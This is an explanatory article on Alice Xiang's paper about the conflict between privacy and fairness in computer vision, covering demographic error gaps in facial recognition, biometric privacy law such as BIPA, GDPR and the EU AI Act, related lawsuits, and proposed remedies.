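# Alice Xiang's "Being 'Seen' Versus 'Mis-Seen'": privacy and fairness in computer vision

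## What does Xiang argue, and why can fairer computer vision need more images of people?

*Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”* (2022) is a 60-page article by Alice Xiang in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Xiang was then Global Head of AI Ethics at Sony Group and lead research scientist for AI ethics at its research arm, Sony AI. The article is about two conflicting wishes people have about computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that works with images. They want companies to leave their pictures out of the collections used to build these systems, and they want the systems to work properly for them. Xiang argues that fulfilling the second wish often requires somebody to give up the first.

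Diversity in Faces, a set of face photographs that IBM researchers released in 2019 to reduce bias, illustrates the conflict. It was well received at first because its faces were far more varied and balanced than those in older sets. Then journalists pointed out that the photographs came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site. Their Creative Commons licences covered copyright, but the people pictured had never agreed to help train facial recognition. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the set to make their own models fairer, faced privacy suits. IBM announced the end of its facial recognition programme, which Xiang attributes partly to the controversy.

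Xiang argues that being absent from training data does not protect people from the finished system's errors, even if it might seem to make them harder to track. The evidence comes from policing. Facial recognition has been less reliable for people of colour, and American police have used it on them anyway. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, on a faulty match. He spent ten days in jail and paid close to $5,000 for his defence before the court dismissed the case for lack of evidence.

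By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. These cases show that inaccuracy did not stop police from using the systems. They are weaker evidence that better data would have helped. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months behind bars after police searched with a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face and arrested him without corroborating evidence. More varied training images would probably not have made that search reliable.

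Xiang's 2021 draft, *Being “Seen” vs. “Mis-seen”*, which she presented at the We Robot conference that September, described a desire to be both "seen" and "unseen". In the published version, people want to be "unseen" yet not "mis-seen". These two desires are hard to satisfy together in practice but, unlike those in the draft, don't contradict each other. Better methods might in principle ease the difficulty, although Xiang calls it an "irreducible paradox".

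### Seen, unseen and mis-seen

Xiang uses the term human-centric computer vision (HCCV) for systems that developers train or test on images of people. This includes facial recognition and the pedestrian detectors in self-driving cars. It also includes some systems that recognise objects, because developers often train them on photographs with people in them.

A person is *seen*, in Xiang's sense, when developers collect and process images of their face or body to build a computer vision system. A person is *unseen* when the data contain no images of them or of people like them. A person is *mis-seen* when a system in use serves them badly by failing to detect them, mistaking them for someone else, mistaking someone else for them, or mislabeling them or their actions, as when software flags an honest shopper as a shoplifter.

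A person whose own photograph is in no data set does not count as unseen if the data sets include "people like them". For example, a system will probably recognise a 70-year-old woman well if its data include photographs of thousands of people who resemble her, even if none are of her. She benefits from those photographs, while the people in them lose privacy.

How a system can mis-see someone depends on its task, and people often confuse these tasks in public debate. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, and where. A lift might use it to count passengers and skip further stops when full. Face verification compares one new face with one stored face, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Face identification compares one new face with many stored ones, as when police compare a picture of a suspect with a collection of driver's licence photographs. Face analysis attaches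 a label to a face, such as "male" or "smiling". A camera that waits for everyone to smile uses face analysis, as do products marketed as reading emotions, which Xiang considers largely unreliable.

Verification and identification work in mostly the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these systems, and its researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain the steps in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers. The system computes a similarity score for two lists and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

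The network in this process learns what tends to distinguish one face from another, not who any particular person is, and in use it mostly compares faces that were not in its training data. This supports the distinction between development and deployment, on which Xiang's whole argument rests. Development is the building and testing of a model, and deployment is its use on people in the world. To pick a named individual out of a crowd, a deployed system needs a reference set of stored pictures of known people to compare with the new face. Your picture in the training data makes the model a little better at faces like yours, but it has to be in the reference set for somebody to find you. The company Clearview, for example, claims to have more than 70 billion face images scraped from the internet. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it more likely that these images mainly form the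 reference set than that Clearview trains on all of them.

Some models, however, keep learning from the images they process during use, and Xiang accepts that privacy should come first in those cases. Xiang adds that this is uncommon, since someone would have to label all the new images.

Xiang also leaves out the question that dominates most public argument about facial recognition, which is what uses the law should ban. She treats whether police should be allowed to search driver's licence photographs at all as a question about deployment, to be settled case by case. She takes no side on whether there should be more or less of this technology. She asks what developers owe to people in the data and to people in front of the camera, given that many of these systems are already in use and unlikely to disappear.

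### Where the bias comes from

Xiang uses "bias" to mean that a system performs worse for some groups than for others, in a way that might disproportionately harm those groups. Xiang traces most bias in computer vision to two causes.

The simpler problem is having too few images of a group. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a system trained on pictures that include only one Black person. The model would probably associate dark skin with that individual and never learn the features that tell one Black person from another. Real data sets produce a milder version of this problem. A 2011 study found that algorithms from Western countries did better on Caucasian faces and algorithms from East Asia did better on East Asian ones. Xiang notes that people show the same pattern, and that contact with other races in childhood reduces it.

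The other cause is spurious correlation, a misleading pattern in the training pictures that the model learns. If the pictures show women mostly indoors and men mostly outdoors, a model that classifies gender will use the background as a cue. Researchers have found models that more often mislabel people as female when the photograph was taken indoors. Adding more pictures of women does not fix this if those pictures are also indoors. The developer needs roughly the same share of indoor pictures for women as for men, and a similar balance for any other association that matters, such as the one between women and cooking.

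Both remedies call for more pictures or better-chosen ones, but Xiang notes that this approach does not work for every kind of AI. Courts in the United States use software trained on arrest records to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Police have arrested Black people for drug crimes at higher rates than others despite similar rates of offending. Gathering more arrest records of Black people would only repeat the distortion, because the records measure arrests rather than offending. Photographs labelled with the right names don't have this problem, because two pictures either show the same person or they don't. More examples therefore improve both accuracy and fairness, at least in verification and identification. Xiang concedes in a footnote that the labels used in face analysis can reflect stereotypes, in which case making the system fairer may reduce its accuracy somewhat.

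A second reason for singling out images is that they are harder to anonymize. A developer can remove much of the privacy risk from a table of figures by deleting the names, but a face can identify someone even without a name attached. Recognition models can also need millions of pictures, while a simple statistical model might need thousands of rows.

Xiang does not claim that fairness depends on data alone. A network's design and training also affect how fairly it performs, and some methods reduce bias without new pictures, for instance by steering a model's attention away from irrelevant background. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's running summary of its tests, supports this point. It explains that under-representation in training data can cause false positives, whereas false negatives depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting underexposes dark skin, and a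 camera that nobody adjusts for a very tall or very short person catches the face at a bad angle. Changing the training data does not correct the lighting or the camera angle.

### How large the gaps are

*Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, made this a public issue. They tested commercial systems that classify faces as male or female and found them much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. People have since cited the study as proof that facial recognition is biased. Grother and colleagues, who set out to measure the same effect in facial recognition, pointed out that the study had tested face analysis instead.

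Their 2019 study was far bigger, testing 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than men, and for the old and the very young than the middle-aged. Several algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which is consistent with training data affecting the error rates but does not prove it. A few highly accurate identification algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives.

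The systems have improved a great deal in the seven years since then. On NIST's test with two good frontal photographs, the error rate fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, but the gaps between demographic groups have not closed. NIST last updated its table of these differences in March 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the top-performing system produced 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rate was about one comparison in 50 for the women and about one in 15,000 for the men. The averages for the ten best systems are less extreme.

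| Groups compared | Ratio of false positive rates, average of the ten best systems |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | about 23 |
| Women to men | about 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | about 2.9 |

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, reported that most of the algorithms developers submit still show such differences.

The largest ratios may be unreliable, because estimates for small groups are noisy and dividing one noisy number by another adds to the noise. Mislabelled visa photographs can also be counted as false matches, and they may be more common in some countries than in others. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. Some developers have narrowed their gaps from one version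 to the next while others have let them widen, which suggests that developers' choices affect the gaps. In age estimation, a face analysis task that NIST tests separately, gaps are shrinking among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's May 2026 trade press report, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

When errors are rare, the ratio between two groups' error rates perhaps doesn't matter much for unlocking a phone. It matters more in identification, where small rates add up because every search makes many comparisons. Grother uses the example of a casino with a list of 500 banned cheats. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is one in a million, the chance that an innocent visitor matches somebody on the list is about 500 times that, or one in 2,000. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino would get about five false alarms a day.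 If the visitors and the people on the list all belonged to a group whose false match rate is 23 times higher, it would get about 115 a day at the same threshold.

In the paper's best-known passage, Xiang asks the reader to imagine a day in the life of someone from an underrepresented group. Their phone does not recognise them. The fare gate at the station doesn't either, and having to queue for a human checker makes them late for work. At a café, the payment system announces that their face does not match the bank account, and a colleague has to pay. The office door stays shut, and the security guard is suspicious. When they work late alone, they are left in the dark because the lighting system detects nobody in the room. Few of these failures would give anyone a case in court, but Xiang argues that together they amount to life as a second-class citizen.

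Xiang admits that the scenario is extreme, and that occasional poor performance is much more likely than such consistent failure. Nearly all the failures in the imagined day are false negatives, and the lights are a failure of detection. NIST found smaller gaps in false negatives, and a second attempt often corrects these errors. The large gaps are in false positives, which lead to wrongful accusations or to a phone that opens for a stranger. The arrests therefore make a stronger case for Xiang's worry than the imagined day does. The scenario still supports the point that if a product works very well for most customers, its maker has little commercial reason to fix it for the rest.

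### What a balanced set of images costs

Suppose, then, that a developer wants to do better and to ask everyone's permission. The first problem is deciding what "balanced" means. Xiang gives an example with three gender categories, three age groups, five ancestry groups, five types of scene, three camera angles and two lighting conditions. To break every spurious link among these, the developer needs pictures for each combination:

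3 × 3 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 1,350 subgroups.

A million images spread evenly over these 1,350 subgroups comes to about 740 each. Adding an attribute with five values, such as hairstyle, would raise the count to 6,750 subgroups and leave fewer than 150 images in each. The categories in the example are also coarse, since dividing humanity into five ancestry groups will hide many differences.

Someone also has to record each person's subgroup, which creates a separate privacy problem. The makers of Diversity in Faces had no data on race, so they computed skin colour and measurements of the face and skull, a method Xiang finds uncomfortably close to the old pseudoscience of reading character from physical features. For another data set, FairFace, online workers were paid to guess each person's demographic group, and pictures on which they could not agree were thrown out. This may well have removed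 people of mixed race and others who do not fit the categories from a data set meant to be inclusive.

Buying images is also expensive. Xiang cites a price of $6 an image from a labelling service and quotes from image vendors as high as $40, depending on how much diversity and annotation the buyer wanted. At those prices, a million images would cost between $6 million and $40 million. Apple has said that it used over a billion images for Face ID, its phone-unlocking system; buying that many would cost at least $6 billion. Not every developer needs so many. Developers often take a general model that someone else has trained and adjust it with a smaller number of images, some of which can be synthetic. Testing a system for bias also takes far fewer images than training one. Xiang's team published FHIBE, a consent-based image set designed for such testing, in 2025.

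Paying for photographs does not produce the right kind of data either. Vendors pay people to photograph themselves to a list of specifications, such as facing the camera, from the side, indoors or holding an object, so the pictures look staged. A deployed system has to handle blurred faces, bad light, several people at once, hats and sunglasses, and a model trained on posed pictures may perform poorly on all of these. Consent forms also have to follow local law, so a paid collection often comes from a single country, with that country's kitchens and streets in the background. Filling a particular gap in the data is even harder. A developer who finds no Native Americans in the data can recruit some, but Xiang warns that approaching a marginalised community for images of its members can easily become exploitative.

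Flickr was attractive because its pictures were candid, varied and free. More than half of the researchers who answered a *Nature* survey did not think they needed people's informed consent to use their face images. Some who thought they did need consent said they would use the data sets anyway, since they could see no other way to do the work.

Companies that run social media or photo storage can collect images of people with consent much more easily than anyone else, because their users upload billions of candid pictures for free and the company can ask them for permission directly. Facebook trained one object recognition model on more than a billion public Instagram images. A university, a public agency or a smaller firm has to pay for such pictures, so a strict consent rule may strengthen the companies that already hold the most. Even these companies cannot get consent from everyone pictured,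 because users also upload photographs of friends and strangers, and the platform would have to recognise those people to check whether they had agreed to facial recognition.

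## How does the law treat being seen and being mis-seen?

Some privacy laws require companies to get your consent before processing your face, and Xiang argues that no legal duty of similar weight protects people for whom a system works badly. A company that breaks these laws has wronged you even if no other harm follows. If a system mistakes you for somebody else, you have a case only if the mistake leads to some other harm that the law recognises, such as an unlawful arrest. Companies therefore have more legal reason to worry about the photographs in a training set than about the customers for whom the product works badly.

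### What the privacy laws require

Most American lawsuits over face data rely on BIPA, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of "hand or face geometry", among other things. Before obtaining any of these, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and must get a written release. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it.

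A developer can hold photographs of people without breaching BIPA, but needs consent to measure the faces in them with software. Yew and Xiang (2022) explain in *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* that courts have treated two kinds of measurement as scans of face geometry. One is the template, the list of numbers that a recognition system compares. The other is a set of landmarks, which mark the positions of features such as the eyes and lips and usually reveal much less about who someone is.

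BIPA matters because individuals can sue under it, which no other American biometric privacy law allowed when Yew and Xiang wrote. Some companies have kept products out of Illinois as a result. Google switched off an app feature there that used people's selfies, and Sony, Xiang's employer, does not sell its robot dog Aibo to customers in the state. Developers elsewhere can't ignore BIPA, because they seldom know which faces in a data set belong to Illinois residents.

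California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers more kinds of data but requires less of companies. Its definition of biometric information includes pictures of faces and hands and the way a person walks. A company has to give notice that it collects this data but does not have to ask first, and people can then ask to see their data, have it deleted, or opt out of its sale. Xiang calls some form of informed consent "the one constant across the various laws", but she concedes in a footnote that the CCPA requires only notice, with rights of access and deletion.

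The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't fit the claim either. Article 6, as the EU adopted it in 2016, lists six lawful grounds for processing personal data. Consent is one, and another is the company's "legitimate interests", provided that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh them. Article 9 is stricter. It bans the processing of sensitive data, including data on race and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, unless one of ten exceptions applies. These include explicit consent, data that people have manifestly made public themselves, and some scientific research.

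None of this makes it easy for a developer to use strangers' photographs. If a friend posted the picture, for instance, the person in it did not make it public. Consent may often be the safest legal basis in Europe, but of these three laws only BIPA requires it. The conflict Xiang describes is therefore sharper in Illinois than in California.

People can withdraw their consent under the GDPR. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but Xiang found no guidance from regulators on what should happen next. It was unclear, for example, whether a company could adapt a new model from an old one trained on a picture that had since been withdrawn. Consent must also be freely given, so if a company pays people for their pictures, a contract that makes them return the fee when they withdraw might look like pressure to stay. Without such a clause, people could take the money and withdraw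 before the company had made much use of their pictures.

When someone withdraws consent, the developer also has to find that person's pictures. This is harder if it has removed names and contact details to protect people, so the right to withdraw encourages developers to keep identifying records. Article 11 of the GDPR weakens this incentive somewhat, since a company need not keep identifying data solely to comply with the regulation. But it does little for the person, who might have to send in a new photograph for the developer to compare with the whole collection using facial recognition.

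### When missing consent counts as an injury

To sue in an American federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a procedural violation alone is not enough. Lower courts then had to decide whether collecting face data without consent was a concrete injury or only a procedural violation.

In *Rivera v. Google* (2018), a federal court in Illinois took the narrower view. Google Photos had made templates of people's faces to group pictures of the same person. Google had stored the templates without consent but not shared them. The court saw no injury apart from the risk of identity theft and dismissed the case.

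The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the opposite result in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019). Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature used face templates to suggest names for people in newly uploaded photographs. The judges held that making a template without consent "invades an individual's private affairs and concrete interests". They worried that Facebook could identify its users in street surveillance photographs, and that a template might unlock somebody's phone. Facebook settled for $650 million and deleted more than a billion templates. Earlier in 2019, in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, the Illinois Supreme Court had held that people could sue over a breach of BIPA without showing further injury. These two rulings best support the first half of Xiang's asymmetry.

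The law has become less clear since then. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit considered Tag Suggestions again in *Zellmer v. Meta*, a suit by a man who did not use Facebook. The trial judge had ruled for the company because it could not get consent from "every stranger whose face happened to be caught on camera", as Business Law Today's *Current Month (June 2024)* reports. The Ninth Circuit held that BIPA protects non-users too, but Facebook still won. The court found that the "face signatures" at issue could not identify anyone and so fell outside the Act, according to Biometric Update's *Meta scores biometric privacy lawsuit win over Facebook non-users*.

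In the blog post *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, Eric Goldman called the Ninth Circuit's opinion confusing. He expected it to undermine many other BIPA cases if it stands, because a lot of biometric data does not identify anyone on its own. Such data could include measurements of the unnamed faces in a training set. However, Illinois courts have final authority to interpret an Illinois statute, and they need not follow the Ninth Circuit.

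Illinois has also reduced the damages a company can owe. Its Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that every scan was a separate violation, but the legislature overturned that ruling by amending the law in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains. Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* gives the limits as $1,000 per person for negligence and up to $5,000 for intentional violations. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the amendment to cases already pending when it passed.

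The change helps employers more than developers of computer vision. Suppose a worker clocks in and out by fingerprint 500 times a year. Before the change, a negligent employer could have owed that worker $500,000, at $1,000 a scan. It now owes at most $1,000. A training set with one photograph each of 10,000 Illinois residents could cost a negligent developer $10 million under either rule.

### What the Vance cases decided

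In 2020 two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued Microsoft and Amazon over Diversity in Faces, IBM's set of Flickr photographs. Xiang sees a hint in the early rulings that judges recognize the difference between developing a system and deploying it. In 2021 the federal court in Seattle dismissed the claim that Microsoft had unlawfully profited from the plaintiffs' biometric data, because they had not alleged that Microsoft's products gave anyone access to it. The same court let the profit claim against Amazon go ahead. Xiang attributes the difference to the possibility that Amazon had put the pictures in the reference set of its recognition product, whereas Microsoft had allegedly used them only to improve its models.

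Xiang doubts that Amazon did this, because police gain nothing from learning that a suspect resembles an anonymous face on Flickr. Yew and Xiang also think it more likely that Amazon used the pictures for training. They contrast the case with *Flores v. Motorola Solutions*, in which the company sold police a searchable database of mugshots, so any search could compare a suspect with the plaintiffs' own faces.

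Both Vance cases ended on 17 October 2022, when Judge James Robart granted the companies summary judgment, meaning that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. Neither company had used the photographs in its products. The order in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes two downloads at Microsoft in February 2019. A contractor wanted images for testing a recognition product that Microsoft was thinking of buying, but rejected these because they were low quality and looked nothing like passport photographs. An intern wanted them for a study of how people judge whether faces are similar. She gave up after about half an hour because the set did not have several pictures of the same person. Researchers working with Amazon also found the set unsuitable, according to *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment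 in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*, an account of the rulings by the law firm Perkins Coie. Xiang's article wrongly states that the two companies used the set to make their models fairer.

The judge decided the BIPA claims on geography. The Act applies only to conduct "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, and the companies' staff and contractors had worked in other states. Microsoft might have stored encrypted fragments of the data in Chicago, but the consent clause governs how a company acquires data, not where it stores it. A separate claim of unjust enrichment failed because neither company had benefited from the data. In March 2024 a judge in California doubted that a similar suit against Google "has legs", according to Law360's case page *Vance et al v. Amazon.com Inc*.

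The hint that Xiang sees is faint because it comes from preliminary rulings on BIPA's profit clause alone. At the same stage, the court refused to dismiss the consent claims, although the companies argued that they had no relationship with the people pictured. On that reading, BIPA requires a developer to get a written release for biometric data whether it plans to train a model or search for a suspect.

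### How much risk comes from training data

Even if courts have not distinguished between training images and reference images, the distinction may still be sensible. Xiang argues that the two dangers judges find most concrete, identity theft and surveillance, have little to do with training. Someone who wants to fool a face lock can build a three-dimensional model of the owner's face from public photographs, whether or not a developer also trained on them. Surveillance depends on who is in the reference set.

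Xiang also raises objections to this view. One concerns control, since people may not want to help build a technology they oppose, even if nobody ever identifies them. Xiang considers the counterargument that training a model is like human learning, and that people can legally learn from public photographs. This does not fully answer the objection, because a person who looks at a photograph does not become a product that companies can sell to the police. Xiang sees two possible legal responses, which are to let each person decide or to restrict what companies may build. Consent forms are often hard to understand and impossible to negotiate, while restrictions rely on regulators to judge well which uses are acceptable.

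Another objection is that somebody can reuse the data to identify people. A training set becomes a reference set once its owner attaches names, and face search engines make that easier by matching unnamed faces with named pictures elsewhere on the web. Xiang replies that the harm still occurs when someone is identified. That is true, but the collection makes the later harm possible, and the people in it can't check where copies have gone. IBM's terms forbade researchers to identify anyone in Diversity in Faces, but IBM sent out copies with links to the original photographs, and Microsoft could not find out afterwards where its contractor had stored one.

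A trained model can also leak faces from its training data. Yew and Xiang cite attacks on commercial systems that reconstructed a person's face given only their name. Such an attack needs a model that already connects faces with names, so it is less of a threat to people in an unlabelled set. But where it works, keeping someone out of the reference set does not fully protect them.

### The gaps for people who are mis-seen

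Xiang sorts the harms of being mis-seen into four kinds. The first is worse service. When Florida used facial recognition to check people applying for unemployment benefits, anyone it could not verify had to wait two to six hours for a video call. The second is a threat to security, as when a phone unlocks for the owner's sister. The third is misallocation, where an error deprives someone of a good or an opportunity. One study found that eye-tracking devices worked less well for Asian participants, so exam software that uses eye-tracking could wrongly flag more Asian students for cheating. The fourth is demeaning representation, and the best-known example is Google Photos labelling a picture of two Black people as gorillas.

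American discrimination law applies mainly to employment, housing, finance and the public sector, so it offers little help to a customer whose phone does not recognise them. Xiang's list of these areas leaves out the federal law against racial discrimination in places such as restaurants and hotels, but it is unsettled whether that law covers practices that do not explicitly distinguish by race.

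Robert Williams's case shows how someone who has been misrecognised can get a remedy. Detroit police arrested Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after a faulty facial recognition match. He sued under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unlawful seizures, and under a Michigan civil rights act that guarantees equal access to public services regardless of race. In June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. Williams could sue because the police had locked him up. The settlement set no precedent on misrecognition and placed no duty on the software's developer.

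Product liability looks like a more natural remedy for a product that works badly. Xiang gives several reasons why it would seldom help:

- Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, mainly covers physical injury and damage to property. It could apply to a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian, but not to the embarrassment of a refused payment.
- A product that works very well for most people is hard to portray as unreasonably dangerous, even if it works much less well for a minority.
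- Courts often judge carelessness by industry standards, and the industry has not agreed how accurate a system must be for each group. Good results on mugshots also say little about how the same system will handle blurred surveillance images.

A customer might win a false advertising suit against a company that called its system unbiased, but companies can avoid such suits by not describing their systems that way. Privacy suits have not provided a remedy for bias either. Yew and Xiang found that courts hearing BIPA cases discussed economic harm and loss of control but gave little attention to discrimination. In *Flores*, for example, the court did not address the additional harm of having one's mugshot in a database that police can search, even though people can end up there after a mistaken arrest.

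### Why companies lack the data to check for bias

A company that wants to test its system for bias needs to know who belongs to which demographic group, but legal caution often prevents it from finding out. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), by Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, with Xiang as senior author, draws on interviews with 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or related policy. They came from 26 organisations. Of the participants, 34 worked for for-profit technology companies, and about 80% were in the United States. In video calls of 60 to 75 minutes, the researchers asked them to describe attempts, including failed ones, to use demographic data to check for bias.

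Almost every participant called access to demographic data a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data usually had age and gender, which the GDPR does not class as specially sensitive. Few had data on race, except in employment, healthcare and parts of finance. One participant said that whenever the team presented an assessment, people asked, "Where's race?" The GDPR often guided legal and privacy teams, even in America. Few participants thought it prohibited collection outright, but many said the usual practice was to avoid the risk.

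Privacy law was one of several obstacles to collecting demographic data and checking for bias. American lenders must collect demographic data for mortgages but are nearly barred from collecting it for other credit. In less regulated fields, participants described a fear that finding bias without a plan to fix it would give someone grounds to sue. Companies also worried about how asking users their race would look when the public already distrusted them with data. A privacy exception alone would not resolve those worries.

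The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, LinkedIn searches and referrals, so the study can't show how common each obstacle is across the industry. Only four participants worked in legal or policy roles, and most of the evidence about cautious lawyers comes from colleagues they had turned down. The study also covers AI in general, not computer vision specifically. Andrus and colleagues do not recommend simply making the data easier to collect. A few of the people who wanted the data for bias checks were not confident that their own employers would prevent other uses.

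## Which remedies does Xiang weigh, and has the law adopted any of them?

Xiang discusses five ways to ease the conflict: exceptions to privacy law, participatory design, image collection by a trusted third party, technical methods that expose fewer real faces, and a new right against being mis-seen. She thinks the exceptions, which she calls carve-outs, have the most serious trade-offs, and she would rather pursue the others. But legislators and courts have since done the most on carve-outs.

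### Carve-outs from privacy law

The broadest exemption would let developers build and test models on people's images without consent, but companies would still need consent for images they use in deployment. Developers could train on any public photograph with a suitable licence. Xiang thinks this would help smaller companies, which have no users of their own to ask for consent. The people in the photographs would lose their say over which systems are built with their images, and copyright would rarely help them because it belongs to the photographer.

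Texas now has a law close to this. *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, amends a state law that requires companies to get consent before capturing someone's face geometry for a commercial purpose. The amendment exempts using such data to develop, train, evaluate or offer AI systems, unless a system is used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". If a company later reuses the training data for a commercial purpose that is not exempt, the rules on storage and destruction apply again, as do the penalties.

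The Texas exemption does what Xiang described for a pedestrian detector, but it's less clear that it does so for facial recognition. The wording could mean that a company loses the exemption if customers use its finished model to identify people, and would then still need consent from everyone in the training set. Xiang's version would exempt the training and regulate the reference set. Under that stricter reading of the Texas wording, the exemption doesn't help with the recognition systems in which NIST measured large gaps.

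The European Union has drawn a line similar to Xiang's distinction between training images and a reference set, but in a ban rather than in its privacy law. Article 5(1)(e) of its AI Act prohibits AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, exclude from the ban image sets for training or testing models "where the persons are not identified". However, they also apply the ban to any database that can be used for facial recognition, even if it has other purposes, so a developer with a well-organised training set might not be sure which passage applies. The guidelines are not binding.

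Scraping that falls outside the ban can still be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the GDPR and copyright law continue to apply. Data protection authorities had already fined the face search company Clearview under the GDPR between 2022 and 2024, by €20 million each in Italy and France and €30 million in the Netherlands. A developer who trains on strangers' faces in Europe therefore needs the same legal grounds as before the Act.

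Another carve-out would limit biometric privacy rules to sensitive fields such as policing, healthcare, finance, employment and education. American discrimination law already applies largely by field, so privacy and discrimination protections would overlap more. Xiang objects that developers often build general models without knowing where customers will use them. For instance, Amazon sells face analysis that can pick the best profile picture, but someone could use its emotion predictions to monitor a classroom or screen job applicants.

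Texas has also made an exception based on purpose, though not one Xiang proposed. Its law no longer requires consent when a company develops or deploys AI to prevent, detect or investigate illegal activity. A shop could apparently use this exception to compare shoppers' faces with pictures of suspected thieves. The exception thus covers deployment, where Xiang sees the greater danger. The Security Industry Association welcomed the change in *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025), because the state's enforcement actions against Google and Meta had left customers unsure what the old law allowed.

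Xiang sees more promise in rules that depend on how easily people can be identified from data. Such rules would give developers a reason to blur faces and to store names separately from pictures. But it is hard to decide what level of identifiability is too high.

*Zellmer v. Meta*, the 2024 ruling on Facebook's tag suggestions, moved BIPA in this direction by interpreting the existing statute. Facebook had turned each face in an uploaded photograph into a "face signature", compared the signature with users' templates, and then deleted it. Zellmer argued that a signature could reveal a person's gender and age. According to an extract on Eric Goldman's blog, the judges replied that these details only narrow the pool of possible matches. The software had also mistaken Zellmer for a woman. According to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*, an Illinois federal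 court dismissed a suit against X the same month, partly because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that the codes X computed from uploaded pictures identified the people in them.

Ferrero (2025) found that lower courts had read *Zellmer* narrowly, focusing on what the company collecting the data could itself do. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal judge let a case about voice recordings continue because the parties disputed whether Meta could identify the speaker from them. Under this approach, BIPA might not cover measurements of an unnamed face in a university's training set but might cover the same measurements at a company with millions of named pictures to compare them with. This gives developers the incentive Xiang wanted to keep names and faces apart, but it protects the person pictured less, since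 someone else may be able to identify them from a copy.

The narrowest carve-out would make it easier for companies to collect demographic data solely to check their systems for bias. The EU has gone furthest in adopting this remedy. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let companies that develop "high-risk" systems process sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a new Article 4a, which also covers all other AI systems and models and the organisations that use them. The Commission had proposed a looser test, but legislators kept the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

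A company that relies on Article 4a must meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data, secures it and controls who can see it.
- Nobody outside the company gets access.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

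This is the closest match to anything Xiang proposed, although the idea predates her article, which cites a similar provision in the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. Article 4a does not remove the other obstacles that Andrus and colleagues found, such as the fear that evidence of bias will help someone sue. The deletion rule may also be awkward for a company that updates its model often, because each new version needs testing again. Outside the high-risk category, companies do not have to use the permission, because Article 4a creates no obligation to look for bias.

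### Participatory design

Participatory design means giving the people a system affects a say in how it is built. For image collection, a developer might agree with a community on which images to collect, who may use them and for what. People who trust the developer and expect to benefit may be more willing to contribute. Xiang discusses a proposal by Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru that AI developers learn from archives, which have long worked with communities to collect records.

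Xiang doubts that the comparison with archives works well for computer vision. People may feel honoured to have an archive preserve their family's history, but few feel that way about a training set. The larger problem is that developers train many computer vision models for general tasks and adapt them later. A company building a security system for a school can discuss with parents and teachers whether the school needs it and what it should do. But the underlying model may have learned from millions of pictures of people elsewhere, who had no part in that discussion. If the model has to work for everyone, the community to consult is potentially the whole human population.

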